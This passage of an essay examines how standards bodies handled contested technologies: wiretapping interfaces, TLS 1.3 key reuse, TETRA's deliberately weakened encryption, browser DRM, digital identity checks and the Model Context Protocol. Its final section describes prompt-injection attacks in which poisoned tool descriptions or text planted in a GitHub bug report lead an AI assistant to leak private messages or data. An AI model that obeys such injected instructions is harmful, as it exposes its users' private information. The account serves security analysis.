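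The review also came more than five years after the RFC. Publishing a design lets experts examine it but doesn't ensure that they will do so soon. Being open also brought Cisco bad publicity. According to OpenNet Initiative's *How Legal Wiretaps Could Let Hackers In* (2010), Cross chose Cisco because it was the only company to have made the details of its system public, and he believed that other systems had similar flaws. Yet Cisco got the headlines, such as Dark Reading's *IBM ISS Researcher Exposes Holes In Cisco's Internet Surveillance Architecture* (2010). After seeing this, a rival that had published nothing might well have decided not to publish its own design.

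### Did the IETF leave the decision to worse designers?

David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who helped design the early Internet, thinks that refusing to write wiretapping standards had a serious drawback. He told members at an IETF meeting in Chicago that the refusal did not prevent such standards: "It just meant they were made by someone else" (Marsan, 2017). He recommended that engineers design protocols to tolerate some outcomes they dislike, while trying to "tilt the playing field" towards the ones they prefer.

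Clark was right about the standards. Baker and colleagues cite interception specifications from ETSI, 3GPP (the mobile phone standards partnership) and PacketCable (a cable industry project). These organisations had fewer doubts about wiretapping than the IETF, and objectors had less influence in them.

If the IETF had taken part, its members might have insisted on notifications that nobody could switch off and limits on where the copies could go, both of which Cross asked for ten years later. This is the best argument for Clark's view. However, some of the weaknesses Cross found came from SNMPv3, which the IETF itself had standardised. He noted that a vendor could not stop the revealing login replies without breaking the standard. IETF review therefore would not have guaranteed a secure wiretapping interface.

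Two later intrusions show how much damage such interfaces can do. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders listened to about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis explained in "The Athens Affair" (2007) that the intruders had planted software in the network's Ericsson switches to secretly turn on the built-in wiretapping functions. Vodafone had not bought the management system that normally controls these functions and logs each wiretap, so its staff had no log to check for unauthorised ones.

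In 2024, US officials found that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American telecommunications companies. In November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had copied some of the information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

Both cases support the IETF's warning that wiretapping functions are themselves a target. They are also evidence that refusing to work on these functions could not protect people from them when the law required telephone companies to install them. But neither case proves that the IETF should have helped standardize them. The Greek intruders attacked telephone switches, which IETF standards did not govern, and nobody has published a full account of how Salt Typhoon reached the wiretap data.

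The refusal did keep those functions out of the protocols everybody uses. A provider can copy packets at its router, but it cannot read messages that the people at each end have encrypted. In December 2024 CISA responded to Salt Typhoon by advising senior officials and other likely targets to use messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read. That advice would have been much less useful if the underlying protocols had included a way to add a hidden listener.

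Refusing to standardise wiretapping also caused fewer problems than refusing to standardise NAT, because a wiretap works within one provider's network and calls still go through when providers use different designs. That is a large part of why the wiretapping policy has held up better.

Clark's argument is stronger when the feature will affect every user of a product, as copy protection in browsers did.

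### Decrypting a company's own traffic

The IETF faced a harder case when it designed TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In older versions, a server could use one long-lived private key to set up all its connections. Banks and other large companies put copies of this key on monitoring devices in their data centres, so that they could decrypt live and recorded traffic to find intruders or diagnose faults. But anyone who stole the key could also decrypt old recordings, so the IETF removed this method from TLS 1.3.

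The replacement is a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In its classic form, the browser picks a secret number *a* and the server picks a secret number *b*. They send each other the remainders of *g^a* and *g^b* after division by a large prime, where *g* is a public number. Each side can then work out the shared key, which is the remainder of *g^(ab)*. Someone who sees only the two messages has no practical way to work out the key. If the server picks a new *b* for each connection and deletes it afterwards, stealing the server's long-term key later doesn't help anyone read old traffic.

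In 2016 a representative of the US financial industry asked the IETF's TLS working group to keep the old method. The group declined. The following year several engineers proposed letting a server inside a data centre reuse the same *b* and share it with the company's monitoring devices. A device that has *b* and captures *g^a* can calculate the key as easily as the server can. A later version required the browser or other client to agree first. The working group did not adopt either version.

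Much of the argument was about whether this was wiretapping. Under the policy from 2000 it was not, because the company is the recipient of the traffic and knows about the monitoring. Opponents pointed out that a company could also give *b* to a government, or a government could demand it, without the person using the browser noticing. The policy had warned about this kind of reuse. But companies needed to inspect their own networks, and the alternatives, such as installing monitoring software on every server, were expensive.

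The supporters turned to ETSI, another standards body, which in 2018 published a variant of TLS 1.3 with a reusable server key, called eTLS. Unmodified browsers can connect to servers that use it. The IETF objected that the name would make people think it was a version of TLS, and in 2019 ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security.

The IETF's refusal kept the weaker method out of TLS itself, where it might have become a normal option for every website. It also made clear that people who choose ETSI's variant are not getting the IETF's protocol. It did not stop ETSI from publishing a standard, and it could not have stopped the practice, since the owner of a server can reuse *b* without anyone's permission. A standards body can't expect to achieve much more by refusing something this easy to build.

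### TETRA's secret encryption

ETSI had made a different choice in the 1990s when it developed the TETRA radio standard. Police forces, armies, railways and power companies in more than 100 countries now use it. ETSI published most of the standard but kept the encryption algorithms secret. Manufacturers could get them only by signing a non-disclosure agreement and building protections against reverse engineering into their radios.

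Of the four algorithms for encrypting radio traffic, ETSI intended TEA1 and TEA4 for general use, TEA2 for European emergency services, and TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere. Hardly anyone adopted TEA4.

Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, of the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, bought a Motorola radio and used flaws in its software to extract the algorithms. Their paper, *All cops are broadcasting* (2023), reported five vulnerabilities, two of them critical. The worst for TEA1's users was that the algorithm immediately compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits.

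An 80-bit key has about 1.2 million billion billion possible values, while a 32-bit key has about 4.3 billion. The researchers tried every 32-bit key in about 52 seconds on a single graphics card made for video games. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take roughly 460 million years. An eavesdropper who finds the short key can read a radio channel's traffic just by listening, and can also read old recordings of it. A further search of about seven minutes recovers the full key, which works across the whole network.

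The designers weakened TEA1 on purpose. According to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of encryption, a Dutch company developed it in 1996 and 1997, and one of the developers said they had to weaken it to get approval for export. ETSI (2023) also said that export controls had determined the strength of the encryption, but denied that this was a backdoor.

Export rules explain the short key. If ETSI had refused to weaken it, many buyers outside Europe might have had no TETRA encryption at all. But the rules do not explain why buyers had to believe they were getting 80 bits. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the journalist Kim Zetter asked Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's committee on TETRA, why ETSI had not told people the real strength, even if it kept the algorithm private. "So, why not indeed?" he answered, adding that the algorithms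 were available only under a non-disclosure agreement. An ETSI spokeswoman said that manufacturers knew about the reduction and could have warned their customers.

Murgatroyd thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, though he admitted he was assuming this. According to Crypto Museum, Midnight Blue later broke TEA1 on a 1998 laptop.

### Whom the secrecy protected

Murgatroyd told Zetter that ETSI kept the algorithms secret on the "strong recommendation" of governments. The usual argument for secrecy is that attackers must first find out how a system works. That may well have delayed some criminals. But manufacturers were putting the algorithms into millions of radios, and an intelligence agency could steal the specification or take a radio apart. Customers were the least likely to know about the weakness. Meijer and colleagues learned that researchers at Ruhr University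 Bochum had already obtained TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but did not intend to publish it.

ETSI said it was not aware of anyone exploiting the flaws on working networks. Zetter objected that an intelligence agency exploiting them would be unlikely to disclose it, and Murgatroyd agreed. An attack on TEA1 requires only listening, so the victim would see no sign of it.

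Secrecy also hid mistakes from ETSI itself. Murgatroyd said that the researchers had shown his committee three vulnerabilities it wasn't really aware of. He argued that all the problems apart from TEA1 lay in the protocol, which was public. This is only partly true. Anyone reading the published standard could have found one of the critical flaws, which lets an attacker with a false base station make a radio reset its clock and reuse old encryption. But a flaw in how radios agree on keys became apparent only once the researchers could see the secret algorithms. They also suspected that the secrecy had discouraged people from studying the public part, and it did make practical tests harder.

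The researchers' own decision to publish had drawbacks. Nobody can repair TEA1 without making it incompatible with existing radios, so some customers had to choose between replacing or updating every device and adding a second layer of encryption. Until they did, publication made eavesdropping easier for people who could not have extracted the algorithm themselves. To limit this harm, the researchers told the affected organisations more than a year in advance and left out some details of another weak algorithm while that process continued. This seems a reasonable compromise, because more delay would have left customers relying on encryption that well-equipped spies could probably already break.

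### ETSI changes its mind

ETSI introduced three new algorithms, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, in 2022. Zetter's *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms* recounts that in July 2023 Murgatroyd insisted these would stay secret too. By October his committee had reached full consensus to publish all seven TEA algorithms, along with those for authentication. ETSI (2023) explained that secrecy was common practice in the early 1990s, but that governments now protect their own networks with public algorithms, and that outside scrutiny can uncover flaws before a system is in wide use. ETSI published the specifications in 2024, including *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms specification; Part 3* (2024).

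Other cryptographers soon made use of them. Meijer and colleagues had noticed an oddity in TEA3 and advised against using the algorithm until somebody had examined it properly. ETSI nevertheless described their work as an extensive analysis that had found no weaknesses in TEA3. Murgatroyd had asked British government cryptographers, who told him the oddity was harmless, but outsiders could not check their reasoning. In *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* (2025), academic researchers reported that part of TEA3 splits into two smaller pieces, which at first looked like a deliberate weakness. According to their abstract, they could not turn it into a practical attack. This is better evidence for TEA3 than ETSI could offer while the algorithm was secret. The same researchers described TEA7, which ETSI had introduced only in 2022, as obviously weakened.

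ETSI's decision did not cover the end-to-end encryption it had advised TEA1 customers to add. Products that provide this encryption are mostly proprietary, and Meijer and colleagues had warned that they could not vouch for them. The Midnight Blue team examined one in 2025, and Schneier (2025) reports in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* that it reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits.

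## Taking part to shape the design: copy protection and identity checks in browsers

Clark complained that the IETF's wiretapping policy left other people to write the standards. W3C took the course he preferred when film companies wanted copy protection in web browsers. Many people in and around W3C disliked the technology, but W3C standardised how browsers work with it, hoping to make it safer for users. It is now doing something similar for websites that ask visitors for identity documents.

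### The argument and its premises

The case for standardising a technology one dislikes has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false.

| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| Companies will deploy the technology anyway | They need the body's help to agree on a common design |
| The body has leverage over the design | Companies have already shipped their own version, or the dangerous part lies outside the standard |
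| The shaped design is safer than the unshaped one | Companies ignore the safety rules, or a more convenient design leads to much more use |
| The gain is worth more than the legitimacy the body lends | The improvements are small, and the body's name wins over people who would have resisted |

Some AI developers reason similarly when they claim that safer open models will draw users away from less safe ones.

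A standards body's leverage comes from what it can offer companies, such as a common design, expert review, an agreement on patents and its good name. Companies get some of these benefits during the work, so the body has the most leverage before the work starts.

Comparing the harm from a single use of each design can mislead, because the safer design may be used more often. If a new design halves the harm from each identity check but websites then run three times as many checks, the total harm rises by half.

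### How Encrypted Media Extensions work

Digital rights management (DRM) is software that controls what people can do with a film or other work after they receive it, mainly to stop them copying it. Until the early 2010s, websites that streamed films relied on plug-ins such as Flash and Silverlight, which users had to install separately.

In February 2012 several W3C members proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), an interface that would let browsers play protected films without plug-ins. According to W3C (2016), Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and W3C's director at the time, ruled in September 2013 that the work was within W3C's scope.

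EME divides the job between the browser and a content decryption module, a separate piece of software that holds the keys:

1. A web page starts to load a film, and the browser finds that the file is encrypted.
2. The page's script asks the browser whether it has a decryption module that the streaming company accepts.
3. The module writes a licence request. The browser hands this to the script, which sends it to the company's server.
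4. The server checks that the viewer is entitled to watch and sends back a licence containing the key, in a form that only the module can read.
5. The script passes the licence to the module through the browser. The module decrypts the film and either returns the pictures to the browser or puts them on the screen itself.

W3C standardised the browser's side of these exchanges. The modules that film companies accept, such as Google's Widevine, Microsoft's PlayReady and Apple's FairPlay, are closed products, and EME does not define their internal workings. W3C therefore insisted in 2016 that EME "is not a DRM standard".

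That is correct about the standard's text, but the standard isn't much use to a film company without a module. EME requires browsers to support one simple open method, called Clear Key. It exposes the key to the page's script in readable form, so it offers little protection against copying. A browser that supports only Clear Key can implement the whole standard and still be unable to play Netflix, because its maker also needs a licence from a module vendor. A reader commenting on Berners-Lee's blog post on the subject quoted a Firefox developer who explained that a module may accept only a particular build of a browser. Someone who compiles the same source code at home may then be unable to play protected films.

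### What W3C asked of the closed module

W3C compared EME mostly with plug-ins, which were separate programs that could contact the Internet and store data without going through the browser. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* explained in July 2017 that, under EME, the decryption module may not make its own network connections and users must be able to clear the data it stores.

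W3C was less strict about sandboxing, running a program with very limited access to the rest of the computer. Sandboxing matters here because nobody outside the vendor can read the module's code. The standard mentions it as one way to meet its rules but does not require it. In W3C's *On EME in HTML5*, Berners-Lee listed the sandbox among the main reasons to support EME, but admitted that the standard did not define how far the sandbox protects the user. Firefox and Chrome chose to sandbox their modules.

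A commenter asked whether Mozilla, which makes Firefox, would be interested in specifying sandboxing. The reply was "Of course", with a link to an earlier request. The working group's chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, answered that the request had been outside the group's charter. W3C had itself approved that charter, which limited its leverage here. In its final decision, W3C conceded that because the modules are closed, the standard "cannot technically enforce a complete protection for users".

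Berners-Lee's better argument compared what a film company learns about a viewer through DVDs, EME and apps. The company learns nothing from a DVD. With EME, it learns that the viewer unlocked the film, and the web page may record more, but outsiders can inspect the page's code. With its own phone app, the company can see exactly how, where and when the viewer watches each part, and can ask for access to things like the calendar. An app on an open computer may go further, and he recalled the Sony rootkit case, in which copy protection software secretly changed people's computers.

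Apps were also the more realistic comparison by 2017, because browser makers were already removing plug-ins. But people have to choose to install an app, while a decryption module usually comes with the browser or is downloaded when a website first needs it. EME therefore made DRM safer for people who would have used an app, but it also brought a closed component to some people who would never have installed an app.

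### The proposal to protect security researchers

In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to bypass DRM, often even for an otherwise lawful purpose. Many other countries have similar laws. So a researcher who takes apart a decryption module to look for security flaws risks a lawsuit.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that belonged to W3C, first opposed EME outright. It then offered to drop its opposition if W3C's members signed a covenant, a binding promise about when they would use these laws. Under the covenant, a member could sue someone for bypassing its DRM only if it also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement, so it could not sue someone merely for bypassing the DRM to find a flaw.

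In its July 2017 appeal, EFF argued that the benefits W3C claimed depended on the covenant. People can't be confident that a sandbox protects their privacy unless outsiders are allowed to attack it and publish what they find. EFF's other example was warnings about flashing lights for people with photosensitive epilepsy. EME leaves room for these warnings, but nobody could watch all of Netflix to write them. A simple program could generate them, but it would have to bypass the DRM to analyze the video.

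A task force of W3C members discussed the proposal for several months and exchanged hundreds of emails. Then, by W3C's account, a large majority of members declined to accept either EFF's text or a slightly different version. But EFF complained that W3C had never formally asked the whole membership for consensus on a covenant. W3C recommended voluntary guidelines for how companies should treat researchers.

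Berners-Lee suggested that the proposal failed because EME did not give W3C enough leverage to extract a promise not to sue, and because the companies in the working group were largely not the ones likely to sue. The second reason points to a weakness in the proposal, since a promise from browser makers would not stop a film studio outside the agreement from suing. But a covenant that included the module vendors would still have removed the most obvious threat to people testing the modules.

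### The vote and the resignation

On 6 July 2017 Berners-Lee ruled on seven groups of objections and approved the standard. He said he supported the aim of the covenant but did not think a minority of members should use it to block work that W3C had chartered without such a condition. EFF then filed what it called the first appeal against the director in W3C's history. It wanted members to vote on whether W3C should negotiate a covenant before publishing EME.

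W3C (2017) reported that 108 members supported the director's decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. About 65% of those who took a side were in favour, which is low for an organisation that tries to work by consensus. W3C had more than 400 members, so fewer than half took part. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved In Secret* (2017) objected to both the secrecy of the ballot and its result.

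W3C published EME as a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard, on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day. In its resignation letter, EFF accused W3C of lending the project "its patent pool, its staff support, and its moral authority" and predicted that browsers would now contain a large component that nobody could legally audit.

### How well the argument held up

Companies probably would have deployed something like EME without W3C. Almost every browser already had EME by 2016, a year before the vote. Yet W3C described the wide adoption in its announcement as "a direct result of broad collaboration in W3C", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its involvement made no difference to whether DRM spread. Without W3C, each browser would most likely have had a different interface, as happened with NAT routers. That would have inconvenienced streaming companies and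 might have pushed more of them towards apps.

W3C's leverage turned out to be modest. It obtained written limits on the module's network connections and storage, and after members complained, it collected the standard's privacy rules in one place to make them easier to find. It did not obtain a sandboxing requirement, the covenant, or a common design for the modules.

The best later evidence on privacy is "Your DRM Can Watch You Too" (2023), a study of Widevine by Gwendal Patat, Mohamed Sabt and Pierre-Alain Fouque. They reverse-engineered the messages between the Widevine module and the licence server and compared how different browsers behaved. W3C's privacy guidelines for EME were reasonable, but it had no way to make every browser follow them, and some followed them much better than others. Many browsers handed over an identifier for the user's copy of Widevine without asking, and the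 researchers built a tool to show how a website could use such mistakes to track users.

The study also shows that researchers could examine a decryption module without the covenant, but nobody knows how many others decided against doing so. American regulators widened a legal exemption for good-faith security research in 2018, which has somewhat reduced the legal risk to researchers there.

EFF was more clearly right about new competitors. W3C had pointed out that some browser makers outside the working group could offer EME with a popular module. But in 2019 the developer Samuel Maddock reported that Google had kept him waiting for months and then refused to license its Widevine module for his open-source browser. He could use the standard's interface, but he needed Google's permission to use it for anything viewers wanted.

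The effect on DRM's legitimacy is harder to measure. Zak Rogoff, a campaigner against DRM, accepted that a refusal would not have stopped DRM immediately, but thought it could have weakened DRM's public standing. Day Against DRM's *Response to Tim Berners-Lee's defeatist post about DRM in Web standards* warned that a standard would give DRM "perceived legitimacy" and encourage companies to demand more of it. Some critics expected publishers to lock up text and images next, but publishers have not done so through EME, which handles only audio and video.

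The dispute also hurt W3C, which lost a member willing to raise awkward objections. Nottingham (2024) reported in *Are Internet Standards Competitive or Collaborative?* that many people still felt significant bitterness about how it ended. On balance, EME was probably better for viewers than a general move to apps would have been. But W3C got less in return for its approval than it might have, because nobody made protection for researchers a condition in 2013, when most browsers had yet to ship the interface.

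### Asking a browser for identity documents

W3C's Digital Credentials interface lets a website ask a visitor's browser for a digital driving licence, identity card or similar document. The visitor keeps these documents in a wallet, usually a phone app. A request works roughly like this:

1. The visitor clicks a button, and the website sends the browser a request for particular facts, such as proof that the visitor is over 18.
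2. The browser or operating system shows a screen where the visitor can choose a document or refuse.
3. The wallet sends back an encrypted answer that only the website can read.

Websites can already make such requests with QR codes or with special links that open a wallet app. These methods bypass the browser, so it can't warn the visitor or block a suspicious request. The new interface routes these requests through the browser. It also prevents a website from learning whether someone has a particular document before they agree to share it.

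Websites will almost certainly ask for proof of age and identity whether or not W3C takes part, because governments are starting to require it. Burt (2026), in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*, reported on a proposed EU law that would extend age checks to social media, app stores, games and AI services, with the EU's digital identity wallets as the long-term method. In the United States, Jones and Morell (2026), in *AgeKey and the Potential Emergence of American-Style Age Verification*, counted dozens of state and federal bills that would require age checks. Simone Onofri (2026), who works on security at W3C, addressed its members in April 2026 in *Security and Privacy challenges of the Digital Credentials API*, treating the arrival of digital identity on the web as settled and how to keep people safe as the only question left.

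### Will easier checks mean more checks?

A website that wants to see identity documents usually has to ask for a photograph of a passport or something equally inconvenient. Many visitors would rather leave, so most websites ask only when they have to. If visitors can respond with one click, websites will lose fewer of them by asking.

The April 2026 draft, W3C's *Digital Credentials* (2026), compares this danger to Jevons' paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource when it becomes more efficient to use. The draft lists several likely harms. More websites would store sensitive documents, so more documents would leak. People who see constant requests would stop reading them. Anonymous or pseudonymous use of the web would become harder. People who have no suitable documents, or don't want to show them, would lose access to forums and other sites they can use now.

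W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which looks after the overall design of the web, took up the same concern in a draft that its members have not yet all agreed on. *Preventing Abuse of Digital Identities* (2025) argues that websites should request government documents only in exceptional cases and never for ordinary logins. It also suggests making some requests fail on purpose, so that websites have to keep another way in for people who can't or won't show a document.

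The group's main example is Aadhaar, an identity system that India's government introduced for access to public services and that now covers roughly a billion people. In 2018 India's Supreme Court struck down a provision that let private companies use Aadhaar, but in 2025 the government again allowed wide private use, partly to promote "ease of living". Even before the 2025 change, employers and others often asked for Aadhaar, although people had a legal right to refuse. Legal limits on identity checks may therefore have little effect, and may later be reversed.

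### What selective disclosure can and cannot do

Selective disclosure lets people prove one fact from a document without showing the rest. In the EU's planned wallet, according to Biometric Update's *EC’s use case manual explains age verification with EUDI Wallet*, users will be able to confirm their age without revealing their full birthdate. One common method uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from data:

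1. For each fact on the document, such as the name, address and "over 18", the issuing government adds a random number and calculates a hash.
2. The government signs the list of hashes, and gives the wallet the signed list together with the facts and their random numbers.
3. To prove the holder's age, the wallet sends the website the signed list, the "over 18" fact and the random number for that fact only.
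4. The website recalculates the hash, finds it in the list and checks the government's signature. It can't work out the name or address from the other hashes, because it doesn't have their random numbers.

This is far better than sending a photograph of a passport, but the signed list can still identify someone. If the wallet sends the same list to two websites, the sites can compare records and learn that they have the same visitor. The government can prevent this by issuing a fresh copy for each website, though it could still recognise the copies if the websites showed them to it. A zero-knowledge proof protects privacy further by letting the wallet prove that it holds a valid signed document without showing the signature.

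The browser can't check that a wallet has done any of this. The designers want wallets to encrypt their answers so that browser extensions and other software on the page can't read them, but this also prevents the browser from reading them. The browser can see that a website asked only for proof of age, but it can't tell whether the wallet also sent an identifier. EME is similar in that the browser controls the exchanges with a closed component but can't look inside it.

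Selective disclosure also doesn't stop a website from asking for everything. The EU plans to make websites register what they will request and why, and the architecture group recommended such schemes as a guide. Where they don't exist, the April draft advises browsers to add warnings and extra steps. W3C can't do much more by itself. It once worked on Do Not Track, a signal browsers could send to ask websites not to track their users. Nottingham recounts that the standard failed because participants could not agree on what tracking meant and nobody had to adopt the result.

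How often websites may demand that users identify themselves is a political question. In *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy*, Nottingham (2025) doubts that technical bodies have the legitimacy to answer such questions for everyone. He would rather lawmakers set the goals and engineers supply technology with suitable options. In this case, W3C would make it technically possible to limit these demands, and governments would require the limits.

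### Where browser makers and civil society stand

Google and Apple support the interface, and their engineers edit the draft with an engineer from Okta, which sells login software. Corbado, which also sells such software, reports that Chrome and Safari released the interface in September 2025. Google also has a commercial interest. Biometric Update's *Google expands Wallet with digital IDs and age credentials in EU* describes Google's plan to build one-click age checks from Google Wallet into Android and Chrome.

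Mozilla took a formal negative position on the interface. But Corbado reports that Mozilla added basic code for it to Firefox 149 in early 2026, without making the feature available to users. A smaller browser can't easily stay out once two large ones offer something that websites may need for legal reasons. Mozilla had faced similar pressure over EME.

Civil society groups have worked on the problem from inside and outside the standards process. Nick Doty of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, wrote a guide to users' interests with a Google engineer, and the draft's designers list it among their references. In June 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and many others signed No Phone Home, a statement about digital identity in general. It asked governments not to adopt systems that let the issuer learn when and where people use their documents. The April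 draft requires protocols to support ways of avoiding or reducing contact with the issuer, which is much weaker than forbidding it.

W3C could have refused the work early on, when it received a formal objection to the planned working group over the harm that digital identity might do to society. A council of senior W3C participants found the concerns serious and valid, but let the work go ahead and recommended that the group consider them. As with EME, W3C approved the work without requiring any particular protection.

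### The state of the interface in late 2026

In April 2026 Onofri counted 91 open issues, including 10 on privacy and 7 on security, and expected the standard to be finished in 2027. Someone had also formally objected to one of the listed protocols because it comes from an ISO standard that is not open.

At W3C's annual meeting in Dublin that autumn, the working group agreed to split the standard into levels. Flanagan, who took part, explained in *The DC API and the Problem of Shared Responsibility* (2026) that Level 1 will cover showing a document to a website. Level 2 will cover issuing, in which a website puts a new document into someone's wallet. No second browser maker had committed to a date for building the issuing feature, and waiting for one would have delayed everything else. She considered the split real progress, but wrote that some of the hardest questions, particularly about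 privacy, remained.

On 30 November the interface was still a Working Draft, a status that does not imply W3C's endorsement. The new edition, W3C's *Digital Credentials* (2026), requires browsers to support every protocol on its list for showing documents. That is demanding, since Safari 26 supported only one, according to Corbado. Another change protects people who refuse a request by giving the website the same error message whether the user cancels or the browser blocks the request because of the user's settings, so the website can't tell which happened.

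Google, however, has not waited for Level 2. Chrome for Developers' *Digital Credentials API issuance ships in Chrome 155* announced that the browser turns on credential issuing by default.

W3C is in a stronger position than it was with EME, because many of the protections belong in the request and the permission screen, which are both parts of the browser. It can probably make each identity check safer than one that starts with a QR code. It can do little to limit the number of checks, which may matter more, and its work is likely to increase that number slightly.

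### A checklist for a working group

A group that is thinking of taking part should settle its main conditions before work begins. It can demand:

- **A charter that includes the main protection.** If the charter leaves it out, companies can later rule it out of scope, as happened with sandboxing.
- **Rules that outsiders can test.** "The module makes no network connections" is a useful rule only if somebody independent can check it.
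- **Legal safety for the people who do the testing.** The promise has to come from the companies that might sue, including any outside the group.
- **An honest comparison.** The group should ask what people would use without the standard, and how much more they would use the technology with it.
- **A safe way to refuse.** Users should be able to turn down a request without revealing why, and websites should have to plan for people who do.

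The group can leave some decisions until later. It can still refuse to approve the final standard, to add protocols with poor privacy, or to include features that only one company has built. It can also refuse to approve the next version until a missing protection is added. W3C overruled the complaint about undefined decryption modules for the first version of EME but left the issue open for later ones. These refusals become less effective as websites come to depend on the technology, and they don't remove code that companies have already shipped.

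A group may be endorsing a technology without influencing it if:

- Companies ship features before the group agrees on them and then won't change them. Early releases are normal, because W3C needs working examples to test a standard, so the warning sign is the unwillingness to change.
- The rules for the most dangerous component are only expectations.
- Nobody can name a protection in the shipped products that the companies had not already planned.
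- Companies mention the standards body in their publicity while their products break its rules.

A reviewer of the Digital Credentials draft also noticed that its criteria required each protocol to have undergone a privacy review, but not to have passed it. Even a review concluding that "this protocol is awful in every way" would have met the requirement.

If several of these signs appear, the group can publish its findings in a weaker form than a standard. W3C's equivalent of an Informational RFC is the Group Note, which states that neither W3C nor its members endorse it. The architecture group published a Note in October 2026, W3C's *User Agents* (2026), which sets out a browser's duties to its user. Browser makers can still follow a Note, but companies can't present it as W3C's approval of their products.

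## Publishing a protocol before its security is settled: the Model Context Protocol

W3C argued about copy protection for more than four years before it approved EME. Anthropic moved much faster with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets AI models use outside tools and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024 without any standard way to check who was allowed to use a server. The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) described MCP as the de facto standard for connecting AI services but concluded that its spread had outpaced its security.

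A shared protocol was meant to reduce the number of connections developers had to write. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source required a custom one. Connecting ten AI applications to twenty data sources could therefore take 200 separate connections. With a common protocol, each application and each source implements the protocol once, so 30 implementations are enough.

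### How an exchange works, and where it can go wrong

The AI application is called the host. Inside it is a client, a connector that exchanges messages with a server, which is a program offering data or tools. Suppose that Maya, a programmer, connects her assistant to a server for GitHub, the site where her company keeps its code:

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server sends back each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
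2. Maya asks for a summary of this week's bug reports. The host gives the model her question along with the tool descriptions.
3. The model picks the tool that lists bug reports and fills in the project's name. The host should now ask Maya to approve.
4. The client sends the server a numbered request containing the tool's name and the inputs.
5. The server fetches the reports and replies with the same number. The host adds the reports to the text in front of the model, which writes the summary.

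A hostile server can do harm as soon as the model reads its tool descriptions, because the model may follow instructions hidden in them. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The NSA describes a demonstration in which an assistant had access to both a legitimate WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then later switched to one that led the assistant to reveal the user's messages.

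A hostile document can do the same in the fifth step, even if the server is honest. Anyone can file a bug report on a public project, and models can't reliably tell information from instructions. In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that text planted in a public GitHub bug report could get an assistant to copy private data into a public project. The NSA blamed broad permissions, since users gave the tools access to all their projects at once.

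### What the first version left to developers

Anthropic's engineers foresaw much of this. The first version of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and that hosts must get the user's explicit consent before using any tool. It also acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so a server receives the same request whether or not the host got Maya's approval.

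The consent rules are also weaker than they look. The specification follows an IETF convention in which words such as "MUST" have their formal meaning only in capitals. The consent rules use a lower-case "must", and the only capitalised keyword in that part is a "SHOULD", recommending that developers build consent into their applications. On a strict reading, a host could comply without ever asking Maya for consent.

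Developers have interpreted the advice in different ways. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found some applications that wait for approval, some that allow a fixed list of actions, and some that keep a log. A log helps Maya find out what happened, but only afterwards.

The first version also left out authentication (checking who is making a request) and authorisation (checking what they may do). Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) said these were "not currently part of the core MCP specification" and let developers arrange their own. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now maintains MCP, explains that the original design was for one application talking to a server on the same computer. Authorisation matters less there, because the server already runs with the user's permissions. But Anthropic expected remote servers too. On launch day, the software developer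 Simon Willison (2024) noted that the specification already described connections to servers over the Internet.

### Five versions in twenty months

The maintainers added authorisation in March 2025, using OAuth 2.1. OAuth lets a user give an application a token with limited permissions instead of a password. The new specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) required safe storage of tokens and encrypted connections for logging in, but made authorisation itself "OPTIONAL".

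Three months later, the protocol required clients to state which server a token was for, so that a malicious server could not obtain one that worked elsewhere (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). The November 2025 version let servers request permissions gradually and set up formal governance for the project.

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation that also received projects from OpenAI and the payments company Block. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025) lists eight founding members at the $350,000 level, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The donation gave Anthropic's rivals some assurance that the company could not change the protocol to suit itself, but it did not by itself make anyone's server safer.

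The fifth version came out on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists two fixes to the login process. Clients must check which login service sent a response, if the response names one, and must not reuse one service's credentials with another. The maintainers also promised to keep outdated features working for at least twelve months before removing them.

The same version no longer required servers to remember each connection, which makes large services easier to run. An analysis by the Internet company Akamai found that this change removed some old weaknesses but created new ones, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026). For example, information that a server used to keep may now pass through the client, where an attacker might alter it. Kale (2026) similarly argued in *MCP's new spec turns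 a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moved more of the security work to developers.

Frequent revisions also make advice outdated. In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, Syed (2026) recommended in June that servers refuse tool requests until an opening handshake was complete, but the July version of the protocol removed the handshake.

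### What researchers found in MCP servers

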